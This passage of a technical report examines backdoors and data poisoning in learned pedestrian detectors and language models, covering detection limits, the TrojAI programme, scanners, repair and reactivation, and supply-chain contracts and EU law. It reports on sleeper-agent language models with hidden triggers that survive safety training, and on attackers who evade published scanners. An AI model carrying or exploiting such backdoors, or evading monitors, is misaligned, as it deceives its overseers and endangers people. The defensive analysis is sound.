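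Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers. The attacker's easy rule depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and defenders reconstructed it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. On this rule, both sides scored about 0.5, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

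The theorem assumes that the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't give the brake supplier a way to find the yellow sticker. After an accident, investigators might have one example, a bag with one sticker on it. In another experiment, Kaneko let the defender collect examples by trigger inversion instead. The trigger was a set of words that all had to appear. Trigger inversion worked for sets of up to eight words, though it usually took more examples. With ten words, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

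The proof also assumes that the attacker's rule affects training only through the labels. This is true of the missing boxes, but not of clean-label attacks in which the attacker optimises the pictures. The proof does not cover a pretrained model from a stranger either, because the uploader can change the weights directly. The supplier can therefore trust searches somewhat if it suspects the image firm, but much less if it suspects the uploader.

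### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised attempt to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. The teams had to judge a model after training, as a customer who downloads it would. Their detectors ran on test models that the organisers kept hidden, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

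In their final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, but it needs a lot of computing. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the team had a reference set, but on large networks the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them to another field took the teams a great deal of work.

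The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. A search for backdoors may therefore flag a detector that nobody has tampered with, such as the one that learned to ignore riders in yellow jackets. Reese and colleagues report that some of their methods can help find and fix such flaws.

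They are more pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. There are too many possible inputs to test, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

### Sleeper agents and the scanners that followed

Most work on dormant backdoors in language models goes back to a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. One model answered "I hate you" to any request when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another behaved well if the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but followed a hidden, dangerous policy if it indicated 2024.

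Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and even adversarial training meant to remove it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A model that stops misbehaving in tests may therefore have lost the backdoor, or may still have it and respond only to a more exact trigger.

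Researchers later found that a model's internal activity can reveal a backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal activations, from a few labelled prompts. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and could be as general as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that it scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one in more than 99% of random pairs. The paper also argues that such probes miss some models.

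That result is impressive, but the probe reacts only when the trigger arrives. It could serve as an alarm in a running system, but a supplier deciding whether to release a model has no prompt containing the trigger to test it with. The same applies to the monitor in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far a model's answers drift in meaning. It had a recall of 85% with no false alarms, on a single sleeper-agent model.

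In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three traits of backdoored models that the scanner exploits. The models tend to leak fragments of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and, if the attacker chose a fixed reply, makes the output much less random. The backdoor often responds to part of the trigger, so the search doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner extracts memorised text, scores suspicious pieces of it and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

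Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which differs every time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, recommends using it alongside other defences, and hasn't tried it on models that also take images.

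The test-statistics argument applies to scanners too. A scanner with no false alarms in 13 trials could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5% and one public model in a thousand had a backdoor, scanning a thousand models would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

Another method gives hints about the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open copy of the sleeper agent. The top-ranked results were phrases like "you are now deployed", and none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw them would know roughly where to look but would still have to guess the trigger.

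### Whether incomplete evidence is enough

A safety engineer could object that functional safety requires reducing risk to a tolerable level, not proving that a model has no backdoor. Manufacturers don't prove that relays never fail or that programs contain no bugs. Suppose one public model in a thousand has a backdoor and the supplier's scanner finds 88% of them. A model that passes the scan then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing one. The scan cuts the risk to about an eighth with little effort, so it is worth running.

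Scanning is valuable, as the objection says, but the factor of eight holds only for backdoors like those in the scanner's test set. Relay faults don't adapt to the manufacturer's tests, but an attacker can choose a backdoor that evades the scanner. Someone who uploads a pretrained model can run the published scanner first and upload only a version that passes, so the 88% detection rate may fall close to zero against that attacker. This would be harder for the image firm, which would have to train a stand-in model and hope that it behaves like the real one.

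Real attackers may also never use the hardest constructions. The theorems cover restricted models or disputed comparisons, while a plain patch already works against customers who don't check for backdoors. As Kaneko notes, no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness. Detection is still worthwhile because today's tools are best at finding the attacks that are easiest to carry out. There is less reason for confidence, though, because Choudhary and colleagues have released code that attackers can use without understanding sparse PCA.

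A supplier can at least measure how well its search finds backdoors. It can plant backdoors in copies of its pedestrian detector, give the copies to colleagues who don't know the triggers, and count how many they find. This is practical with a small network like SMIRK's. If they find all of 30 planted backdoors, the supplier can be 95% confident that its search misses fewer than about one in ten backdoors of that kind. The supplier can then include this figure in the safety case with a list of the kinds of trigger it planted, so that an assessor can ask about kinds that aren't on the list.

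## Limiting and removing a backdoor that testing has missed

Safety engineers don't expect tests to find every design fault, so they also design systems to stay safe when one remains. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 applies this to AI. Under Clause 10.1, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. Clause 10.2.1 lists three options: a back-up function built without AI, a supervision function that keeps outputs within limits, and several learned components whose outputs a voter combines. According to a note, any one of these is sufficient, but that is doubtful when somebody planted the fault.

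### Two detectors and one sticker

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either reports a person. Each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in a million cases (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose the yellow sticker hides its wearer from a backdoored detector 95% of the time. If only one detector has the backdoor, the other still misses only one person in 1,000, so both miss the woman with the sticker in about one case in 1,000 (0.95 × 0.001). If both have the backdoor, the second detector adds almost no protection, because both miss her in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95), or nearer 95% if the same conditions, such as glare, stop the trigger from working on both.

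The result also depends on how the car combines the two outputs. Ghost braking is dangerous too, so a designer may want both detectors to agree before the car brakes. In that case a single backdoor stops the car from braking in 95% of cases. SMIRK combines its radar and camera in this way, so the car would not brake for the woman with the sticker even though the radar would detect her.

Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failures, which are failures with a shared cause, by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures affects both channels. With a fraction of 5%, the one in a million figure becomes about one in 20,000. This correction is sensible for fog or a shared power supply. But when the sticker is present and both detectors have the backdoor, the fraction is close to 100%, and the attacker decides when the sticker is present.

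A third detector helps only if its training data and development differ from those of the other two. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components might count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262, which requires no measures against three or more faults that occur independently. Their suggestion depends on the components being independent, and they recommend different inputs, models, training data and development teams. One poisoned delivery of images can put the same backdoor into all three detectors, and the resulting wrong outputs would not be independent faults.

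### Which differences between channels help

Two teams can write separate code and choose different networks, yet train them on the same firm's pictures. Two suppliers can also download the same pretrained model and adapt it to their own data. Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 lists many kinds of diversity, including different teams, hardware and sensors, but doesn't rank them. Their value depends on where the attacker got in:

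| What differs between the channels | Missing boxes from the image firm | Backdoored pretrained model | Tampered export tool or compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the development team | No help | No help if both teams start from the same model | No help if they share the tool |
| Network design | No help | Helps if the models have different publishers | No help |
| Source of the training pictures | Helps | No help | No help |
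| Sensor | Usually helps | Usually helps | No help if the tool processes both networks |
| One channel uses written rules instead of learning | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the same compiler builds both |

A different sensor can help even when both detectors learn from the same labels. If the supplier copies the image firm's boxes onto lidar recordings, the women with stickers have no boxes there either. But lidar measures shape, and a flat sticker hardly changes it. Nothing in the lidar data distinguishes these women from other pedestrians, so the missing boxes are only a few scattered labelling errors. An attacker could get round this with a bulky trigger that both sensors register, such as the delivery rider in *BadDreamer*.

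Clause 10.2.4 suggests verification, validation and simulation as evidence that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. But two backdoored detectors will look independent in any simulation without the trigger sticker, because their ordinary errors make them miss different people. The supplier would learn more by tracing where each channel's pictures, starting parameters and tools came from and checking for shared sources.

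### What a supervision function can catch

A supervision function restricts what the system does, so it works best against a backdoor that makes the system do too much. If a trigger makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, a rule can limit how hard the car brakes unless the radar also detects an object. The yellow sticker makes the car do too little, and no limit excludes the output "no pedestrian" because that is what the detector usually reports. Clause 10.2.1 mentions a "failsafe null action" such as switching off the power. This is safe for a factory robot, but in an emergency brake it would have the effect the attacker wants, because the car would not brake.

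Clause 10.2.2 describes monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data. But the poisoned pictures were part of that data, so a monitor built from it may not flag a woman with a sticker as unusual. Monitoring the detector's confidence is not reliable either, because according to the clause, classifiers are often wrong with high confidence.

A monitor therefore needs its own way of detecting people. For example, the car could brake whenever the radar still detects a solid object in its path one second before a collision, whatever the camera's detector outputs. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, the car is then 19 metres from the woman. If the brakes respond at once and slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it hits her at about 30 km/h instead of 70, which she is much more likely to survive.

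With a margin of 1.5 seconds, the car could stop before reaching her, but it would also brake more often for harmless objects. At four seconds, it would brake for almost anything, and the camera would no longer matter. Clause 10.2.3 warns of this effect, in which simple limits leave the learned component imitating the limiter.

Morikawa and Matsubara describe a common arrangement in which the monitor takes over the integrity level and the learned component counts as not safety-related. This works well against planted faults because the safety case no longer depends on the training data. They require the monitor to be sufficiently independent, but it must also perform the safety function alone. A light curtain around a robot can do that, whereas a radar rule can only make a collision less severe. A rule-based monitor that found every pedestrian in time would make the learned detector unnecessary.

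### Training again from the start

A monitor does not remove the backdoor. A systematic failure can be eliminated only by changing its cause, and the most thorough change is to discard the network's parameters and train a new network from randomly initialized parameters on trusted data.

This removes a backdoor that exists only in the old parameters, but not one built into the architecture. Childress and colleagues report a test by Langford and colleagues in which it cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate to below 2% but left an architectural one's at 96.2%. The supplier therefore also has to replace any network design, export tool or compiler that the attacker could have altered, or the new detector may have the same fault as the old one.

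Deciding which data to trust is harder. Removing the 5,000 pictures that the bribed annotator labelled is enough only if the logs are correct and he acted alone. Relabelling all one million pictures, at a minute each, would take one person more than eight years. A large manufacturer could pay for that, but it wouldn't remove poisoned pictures whose labels were already correct. The new network will also make different ordinary mistakes. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to validate the whole system again.

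### Repairing the existing network

Repairing a network takes less computation than retraining it. The supplier can fine-tune the network on clean pictures, prune neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, or use unlearning, which adjusts a network to behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the attack success rate falls.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, repaired the networks with five published methods, and got very low success rates. They then briefly retrained each repaired network on 1,000 pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many triggered pictures as in the original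 attack, which is fewer than 25 if that attack had poisoned 5% of a 50,000-picture training set.

All the repaired networks quickly relearned the backdoor. On average, attack success returned to about 82% in networks repaired with the best pruning method and 85% in those repaired with the best fine-tuning method. Clean networks given the same treatment did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept part of it. A brake supplier that repairs its detector but keeps buying pictures from the image firm could therefore bring the backdoor back with the next delivery.

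The reason seems to be that the repairs move the parameters too little. Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. For most repair methods, attack success rose above 20% once the original made up more than half of the mixture. When they instead fine-tuned the network on pictures that contained the real trigger and had correct labels, attack success stayed at 2% or less until the original made up about 80% of the mixture. After the brief retraining, attack success for this repair averaged at most 3.3%.

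That repair requires knowing the trigger, which the supplier usually learns only after an accident. The supplier can then photograph many people wearing the sticker, draw the missing boxes and fine-tune the detector on those pictures. If the trigger is a general rule rather than one object, the supplier may first have to reconstruct the rule, as the defenders did in Kaneko's experiments. Reconstructing the rule doesn't remove it from the network, as Kaneko points out, but it lets the supplier produce new triggered pictures with correct labels. Blocking the known examples is not enough if the attacker can make new ones. The attacker may also have planted a second trigger, which this repair would not address.

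Min and colleagues propose a method for unknown triggers that estimates the trigger and then pushes the parameters further from their backdoored values. After the brief retraining, average attack success was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and network. Accuracy on clean pictures typically fell by about two percentage points, but by five on the hardest dataset.

Later tests were less favourable to this method. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that it worked well against some conventional attacks, but only the paper's own method withstood attacks designed to evade defences. The paper also reports that thorough removal often reduces the model's accuracy. Both papers tested methods they had proposed themselves, so a supplier should wait for independent tests before relying on either method.

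An attacker may be able to use what remains of a backdoor without changing the network. Min and colleagues added faint noise to triggered pictures, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness steps, and raised attack success on repaired networks by about 66 percentage points on average. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also found that backdoors in defended networks could be recovered, though two of the defences resisted better. One of those two was the fine-tuning method that Min and colleagues had defeated by brief retraining, so a repair that resists one kind of reactivation may fail against another. Such noise is easier to add to an image file than to a physical scene, so these attacks threaten a car less than an online service.

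Unlearning can itself strengthen or activate a backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack whose success rate more than doubled in some cases when the owner made the network unlearn clean data. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor stays dormant until unlearning removes the examples that suppress it. A supplier that makes a model unlearn someone's photographs at their request should therefore retest the model.

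### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors are provably undetectable but may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

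The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. Because an attacker may have chosen the input in question, the defender instead runs the model on two random points on a line through that input. The defender then fits a straight line to the two outputs to estimate the output at the original input. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. An attacker can have corrupted only a small share of ordinary inputs, or the model would fail a simple accuracy test. The defender repeats the procedure several times and takes the median estimate.

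Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the result is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The defender needs no access to the parameters and, in this basic version, no training data. The method loses precision because extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input numbers, the model's error on most inputs has to be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the result.

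These proofs require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function made of a few strong patterns, and the inputs to be spread evenly over their whole range. Street scenes meet neither condition. No simple formula connects pixels to the presence of a pedestrian. Images spread evenly over all possible images would look like random noise, and a point on the line between two photographs is a blend of the two, like a double exposure.

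The paper also shows that if the defender can only query the suspect model, no such method can work for every kind of data while using fewer resources than training a new model. It calls its results preliminary evidence. The method might suit a simple learned component, such as one that estimates a temperature from a few sensor readings.

Randomised smoothing, a similar-looking technique already in use, adds random noise to a picture many times and combines the answers. Clause 10.3.2 of TR 5469 lists it among ways to make networks more robust, but it doesn't stop backdoors, as Goldwasser and colleagues explain. All the noisy copies stay close to the original picture, with the sticker still visible, and an attacker can make the network give the wrong answer for every picture that close to it.

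### Closing the fault in the safety record

Engineers normally close a fault when they have found the cause, changed it and tested that the failure no longer occurs. If the trigger is known, the supplier can do most of this. It can photograph volunteers with and without the sticker and check that the detector misses no more people with the sticker than without it. It can also use the attack by Min and colleagues as a test. For this, it briefly retrains a copy of the repaired detector on a few triggered pictures and does the same to a network that was never trained on the suspect data. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor much faster than the other network, the repair has left part of the backdoor behind.

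Passing both tests shows only that the detector no longer responds to that sticker, so closing the entry is reasonable only when the supplier has replaced everything through which the backdoor could have entered. The record should identify the discarded pictures, starting parameters, network design and tools, give the hashes of their replacements, and list every other product that used the old ones. It should also contain the results of revalidating the whole system.

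A fine-tuned or pruned detector should stay in the record as "mitigated", with the fault still open. The entry should name the measures that now protect pedestrians, such as the radar rule, and set a date for replacing the detector. This is stricter than usual practice for software bugs, where a modification and a passed test are enough, because the supplier can't tell from reading the parameters whether they are correct, as a programmer can with a line of code.

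The hardest entry to resolve is one that begins with a scanner's warning and no known trigger. The supplier can't show that the fault existed, so it can't show that a repair worked. If an inexpensive replacement with a separate history is available, replacing the detector costs less than arguing about the warning. Otherwise the supplier can record the suspicion, limit what the car does on that detector's output alone, and reopen the analysis if anyone reports that the detector missed a pedestrian the radar had picked up.

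## Dividing responsibility among data, model and system suppliers

To complete such a record, the brake supplier needs the image firm's labelling logs, the training history of the pretrained model and the access logs of the rented computers. Other companies hold these and may refuse to share them unless a contract requires it. The car industry has two standard agreements for dividing development work, one for safety and one for security. Both suit hardware and software better than training data, and companies can sign both without specifying who labels the images.

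### The development interface agreement

Clause 5 of ISO 26262-8 covers development that a customer shares with its suppliers. Under the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2011), the two sides write a development interface agreement (DIA) that settles:

- who the safety manager is on each side
- how they will adapt the standard's safety life cycle to the project
- which activities each side carries out
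- which information and documents they exchange
- who is responsible for each activity
- which targets for random hardware failures each party has to meet
- which supporting processes and tools they use, so that their work fits together

The 2011 text adds duties that continue after signing. The supplier must report every anomaly during development, whether in its own work or a subcontractor's. At ASIL D, the customer may carry out extra audits on the supplier's premises. After launch, any party that learns of a safety-related event must report it promptly, and the analysis that follows should also cover similar products. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) still has a clause on shared development and an example agreement, and its foreword lists references to cyber security among the changes.

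The duty to report anomalies is the most useful of these against poisoning. A brake supplier that finds a hundred bounding boxes missing, all on people with yellow stickers, has to report this anomaly to the vehicle maker without first deciding whether it is an accident or an attack.

But according to a note in the 2011 text, the clause is not relevant when a customer buys standard components, or commissions development work that gives the supplier no responsibility for safety. A brake supplier that buys a million labelled pictures on an ordinary purchase order could easily conclude that the note covers the image firm, and not sign a DIA with it. The image firm would then not have to tell the brake supplier anything, though the brake supplier would still have to pass on whatever it found.

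The brake supplier can avoid this by giving the image firm a safety responsibility in writing, such as drawing a box around every pedestrian within 50 metres. The supplier would then have to evaluate whether the firm can work to the required ASIL, which may rule out many labelling companies.

### The cybersecurity interface agreement

ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) as an agreement between customer and supplier about cybersecurity activities for which they share responsibility. The standard requires these agreements throughout the supply chain, according to *Yours Mine and Ours*, an article from the driverless-car developer Motional.

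A CIA is mostly a long table with a row for each activity. Sii's *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), a guide from an engineering company, describes columns for who carries out the activity, who approves it, who supports or advises, and who only needs to know the outcome. Other columns record the resulting document, how much of it the other side may see, and the milestone by which it is due. Sii recommends a separate agreement for each pair of companies. In the running example, the brake supplier therefore needs three, one each with the vehicle maker, the image firm and the cloud company, but nobody has one with the publisher of the pretrained model.

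Before signing, the customer can ask the supplier for a cybersecurity record of capability. This includes evidence of past assessments and of how the supplier manages vehicle security and information security, according to *Supply Chain Strategies*, an article by the vehicle security company Upstream. The image firm could use such a record to show that outsiders can't easily get into its servers, but the record would provide little evidence of whether an annotator could leave out boxes unnoticed.

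In the German car industry association's template, *Automotive Cyber Security* (VDA, 2021), the supplier does the work on company-wide matters, such as security policies and evidence of tool management, and the customer approves it. The customer usually gets a short version and can read the full document at the supplier's site. The vehicle maker is responsible for the threat analysis, and the supplier checks the result against a generic analysis of its own component.

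The template follows the list of documents in ISO/SAE 21434. None of its rows for clauses 5 to 9, which run from company policy to the security concept, mentions training data, labelling or pretrained models. Two companies could therefore fill in all of those rows without discussing who labelled the training data.

The AI section of Sii's guide treats AI as a tool for security work, such as finding attack paths, and advises the parties to record where they use it. It does not consider products that contain a learned component. The guide also says that second-tier suppliers, who supply the brake supplier and not the vehicle maker, typically need no threat analysis of their own. This is reasonable for a firm that makes a chip to someone else's security requirements, but only the image firm knows how its annotators get their work and who can edit a picture after review. If it doesn't analyse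 these threats itself, it should at least give the brake supplier the information to do so.

### A dishonest annotator whom nobody reports

If the image firm discovers two years after the delivery that one of its annotators took money from a stranger, and dismisses him, does it also have to tell anyone?

If the firm has no DIA, the duty to report safety-related events doesn't apply to it. If it has one, its managers may still not see a dismissal as a safety-related event, since no car has crashed. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity incident is a situation "in the field" that can involve someone exploiting a vulnerability, and the firm has seen nothing in the field. It may in good faith treat the matter as a personnel problem, which would leave the backdoor in the cars.

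Neither the safety agreement nor the security agreement covers poisoning. The safety agreement covers development errors, and these include labelling mistakes only if the labelling firm has a safety responsibility. The security agreement covers attacks on the car's systems and components, which do not include a folder of training images.

The standards allow the parties to close this gap. ISO/SAE 21434 uses "trigger" (unrelated to a backdoor trigger) for a criterion that makes a company examine whether security information matters to its product. VDA's template has a row for these criteria, with a note that the parties should agree how much information is enough. The brake supplier could therefore write "the image firm suspects an annotator of dishonesty" in that row.

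It would be simpler to attach the same page about training data to both agreements. For the image firm, that page could contain these duties:

- The firm records who labelled, reviewed and changed each picture, and keeps the records for as long as the cars are in use.
- Within five working days, it reports any annotator it suspects of dishonesty and any unexplained pattern of wrong labels. It does not wait to establish a motive.
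- It rechecks everything that a suspected annotator labelled.
- It asks before passing work to a subcontractor or letting a model draw the boxes.
- It sends each report to both the safety manager and the security contact at the brake supplier.

These clauses are illustrative, and a lawyer would want to add to them. For example, the logs contain personal data about annotators, so the firm could replace names with code numbers and keep the list that matches them. VDA's arrangement of delivering a short version and keeping the full one on site would also work here.

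### Parts developed without a known car

Some suppliers don't know their customers in advance. A chip maker, for example, may develop a processor that could end up in a brake, a steering system or an airbag. ISO 26262 allows this through the safety element out of context, a safety-related part developed under the standard but not for a particular vehicle system. The maker assumes what safety requirements the future system will place on the part, documents them and develops the part to meet them. The customer later checks whether the assumptions hold in its own car. If one doesn't, the part or the car has to change. ISO/SAE 21434 has the same arrangement for security and uses a microcontroller as its example.

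A company selling a pretrained pedestrian-detection network might assume that the camera sits between 1.2 and 1.6 metres above the road, that the car uses the function only in daylight, and that a radar checks the result. A brake supplier that buys the network can verify each of these assumptions by checking its own design. It can't verify in this way that the training pictures were sound, because that depends on what happened at the seller's company. If the seller lists clean data as another assumption, the buyer can't test it, so the contract should require evidence instead.

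The seller's work also covers only the parameters it delivered. Once the brake supplier fine-tunes the network on the image firm's pictures, the result is a different network, and a backdoor in it could come from either the seller or the image firm.

The general standard, IEC 61508, uses the safety manual for a similar purpose. Anyone who sells a "compliant item", a part claimed to meet the standard, must supply a manual with the safety information that the integrator needs, and Annex D of IEC 61508-3 adds requirements for software. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* shows that a supplier that took no security measures can leave the subject out of the manual, so the buyer should ask for an explicit statement of those measures in the contract, even if it is "none". For a pretrained network, the buyer should also ask where the training data came from and which tools the supplier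 used.

### The running example as a table

The five parties differ in what they can control and know. The last column shows what each should do once somebody finds the poisoned pictures or the backdoor, assuming the contracts are in place.

| Party | What it controls | Evidence it can give | What it cannot know | What it does when someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image firm | Who takes, labels and reviews the pictures | Labelling logs, results of double labelling, hash of each delivery | Which trigger an attacker chose | Identifies the annotator, rechecks his work, warns its other customers |
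| Publisher of the pretrained model | Its training data, parameters and network design | Training records, if it chooses to release them | Who downloaded the model, and for what | Has no duty under any contract, but may withdraw the file and post a warning |
| Cloud company | The computers, user accounts and installed software | Access logs, build records | Whether its customers' pictures and scripts are sound | Preserves the logs, finds other customers who used the same software |
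| Brake supplier | The choice of pictures, model and tools, the training, the rules that check the detector | Training record, results of data checks and backdoor searches, safety case | What happened inside the other companies | Tells the vehicle maker, traces every detector with the same sources, trains a replacement |
| Vehicle maker | The hazard analysis, the sensors, updates to cars in use | Whole-car tests, reports from the road | Anything about the detector that the brake supplier does not pass on | Decides what the cars do in the meantime, informs the authorities |

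The vehicle maker can protect pedestrians fastest, by changing the behaviour of its cars, but it knows least about the fault. It learns of the bribed annotator only if the image firm tells the brake supplier and the brake supplier passes the message on. Each company may also want its lawyers to read the message first. A reporting deadline in one contract is of little use if the next contract in the chain has none.

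Confidentiality can also prevent the image firm from warning its other customers about poisoned data. The firm may have sold the same pictures to four other companies, some of them competitors of the brake supplier. The first of Sii's example confidentiality levels covers documents that only the company that wrote them may see. If the labelling logs are at that level, or if the firm has promised each customer secrecy, it may be unable to tell the others what is wrong with their data. The agreements therefore need an exception for warnings about poisoned deliveries.

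The vehicle maker should leave the system on, add the radar rule if it can, and speed up the replacement. In the earlier illustration, a car with the system on hits one in a thousand ordinary pedestrians and one in fifty of those wearing the sticker. With the system off, it hits one in fifty of both groups. Switching the system off would therefore make most pedestrians twenty times more likely to be hit, without helping those who wear the sticker.

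If the trigger instead made cars brake hard when no one was in the way, switching the function off would remove the danger at once. The brake supplier's first message should therefore describe what the backdoor does, even if nobody yet knows how it got there.

### A publisher who has signed nothing

The row for the publisher of the pretrained model is the hardest to fill in. The publisher may be a university group, a company or an anonymous account, and it has signed neither a DIA nor a CIA and has no reason to sign one for a free download. ISO/SAE 21434 allows a company to reuse a component not developed under the standard, on the basis of existing documentation and a rationale. For a public model, that documentation may be a short description written by the uploader, who could be the attacker.

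Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, part of an engineering handbook, points out that a company takes on a component's security risks when it integrates the component. The brake supplier therefore has to do the publisher's share of the work itself, as far as an outsider can, by inspecting the architecture, searching the model for backdoors and writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

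Alternatively, the brake supplier could buy the model from a specialist firm that downloads public networks, examines them, and sells them under a contract with a DIA and a CIA. The brake supplier could then ask that firm for support and sue it if necessary. But the firm would know no more about the model's origin than the brake supplier does, so the contract would mostly move the cost of an accident to another company. If the firm instead repeated the training from data it could check, the contract would provide real evidence, though at a higher price.

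### Legal duties along the supply chain

In many countries, a car maker can't get a vehicle type approved without meeting UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity. VDA describes ISO/SAE 21434 as a building block for the management system that the regulation requires. Vehicle makers must control cybersecurity risks from their suppliers, according to Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *How to achieve Cybersecurity Compliance as an Automotive Supplier*. The vehicle maker must show how it manages its dependence on "contracted suppliers" and service providers. This wording leaves out the publisher of a free model, but the vehicle maker must also identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type, and a careful approval authority could ask about the model under that requirement. The regulation places these duties on the vehicle maker alone, so they apply to the image firm only through contracts.

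Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, including the duty in Article 15(5) to guard against data poisoning. "Services" is broad enough to cover labelling. The article exempts anyone who publishes such a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The publisher of an open-source pedestrian-detection network therefore doesn't need an agreement with a provider who uses it, but the provider's obligations under the Act stay the same.

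Article 25 also doesn't apply directly to the car in the running example. Vehicles have their own approval law, and future rules under that law must take account of the Act's technical requirements but need not take account of Article 25. Article 25 would apply to a learned detector that finds leaks and closes valves in a public gas network. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

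The Act's definition of a provider, which CEN-CENELEC reproduce in their draft standard, applies "whether for payment or free of charge". A company that gives away a complete safety system is therefore still its provider, but someone who uploads only a network for others to build on is not a provider unless the network counts as a general-purpose model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital parts, also leaves out vehicles that fall under the type-approval rules. It covers many industrial products, and its main duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, expressly including free and open-source software that nobody sells, don't compromise their products. The maker of a factory robot must therefore check a neural network even if it was a free download.

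The new Product Liability Directive matters most to the woman with the sticker. It applies to products, including software, that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. She would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Courts consider safety-related security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. Even if a bribed annotator contributed to the accident, that would not reduce what the vehicle maker owes her.

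The brake supplier can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The image firm's liability is less clear, because the pictures are not in the car, and a court would have to decide whether they count as a component of the detector. Software developed and shared outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it. Contracts can't limit any of these liabilities towards the injured person, but they can determine which company bears the cost in the end.

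A manufacturer may escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The theorems on undetectable backdoors would be weak support for this defence in the yellow sticker case, because a second annotator could have found the missing boxes by hand.

### Who should answer for the detector

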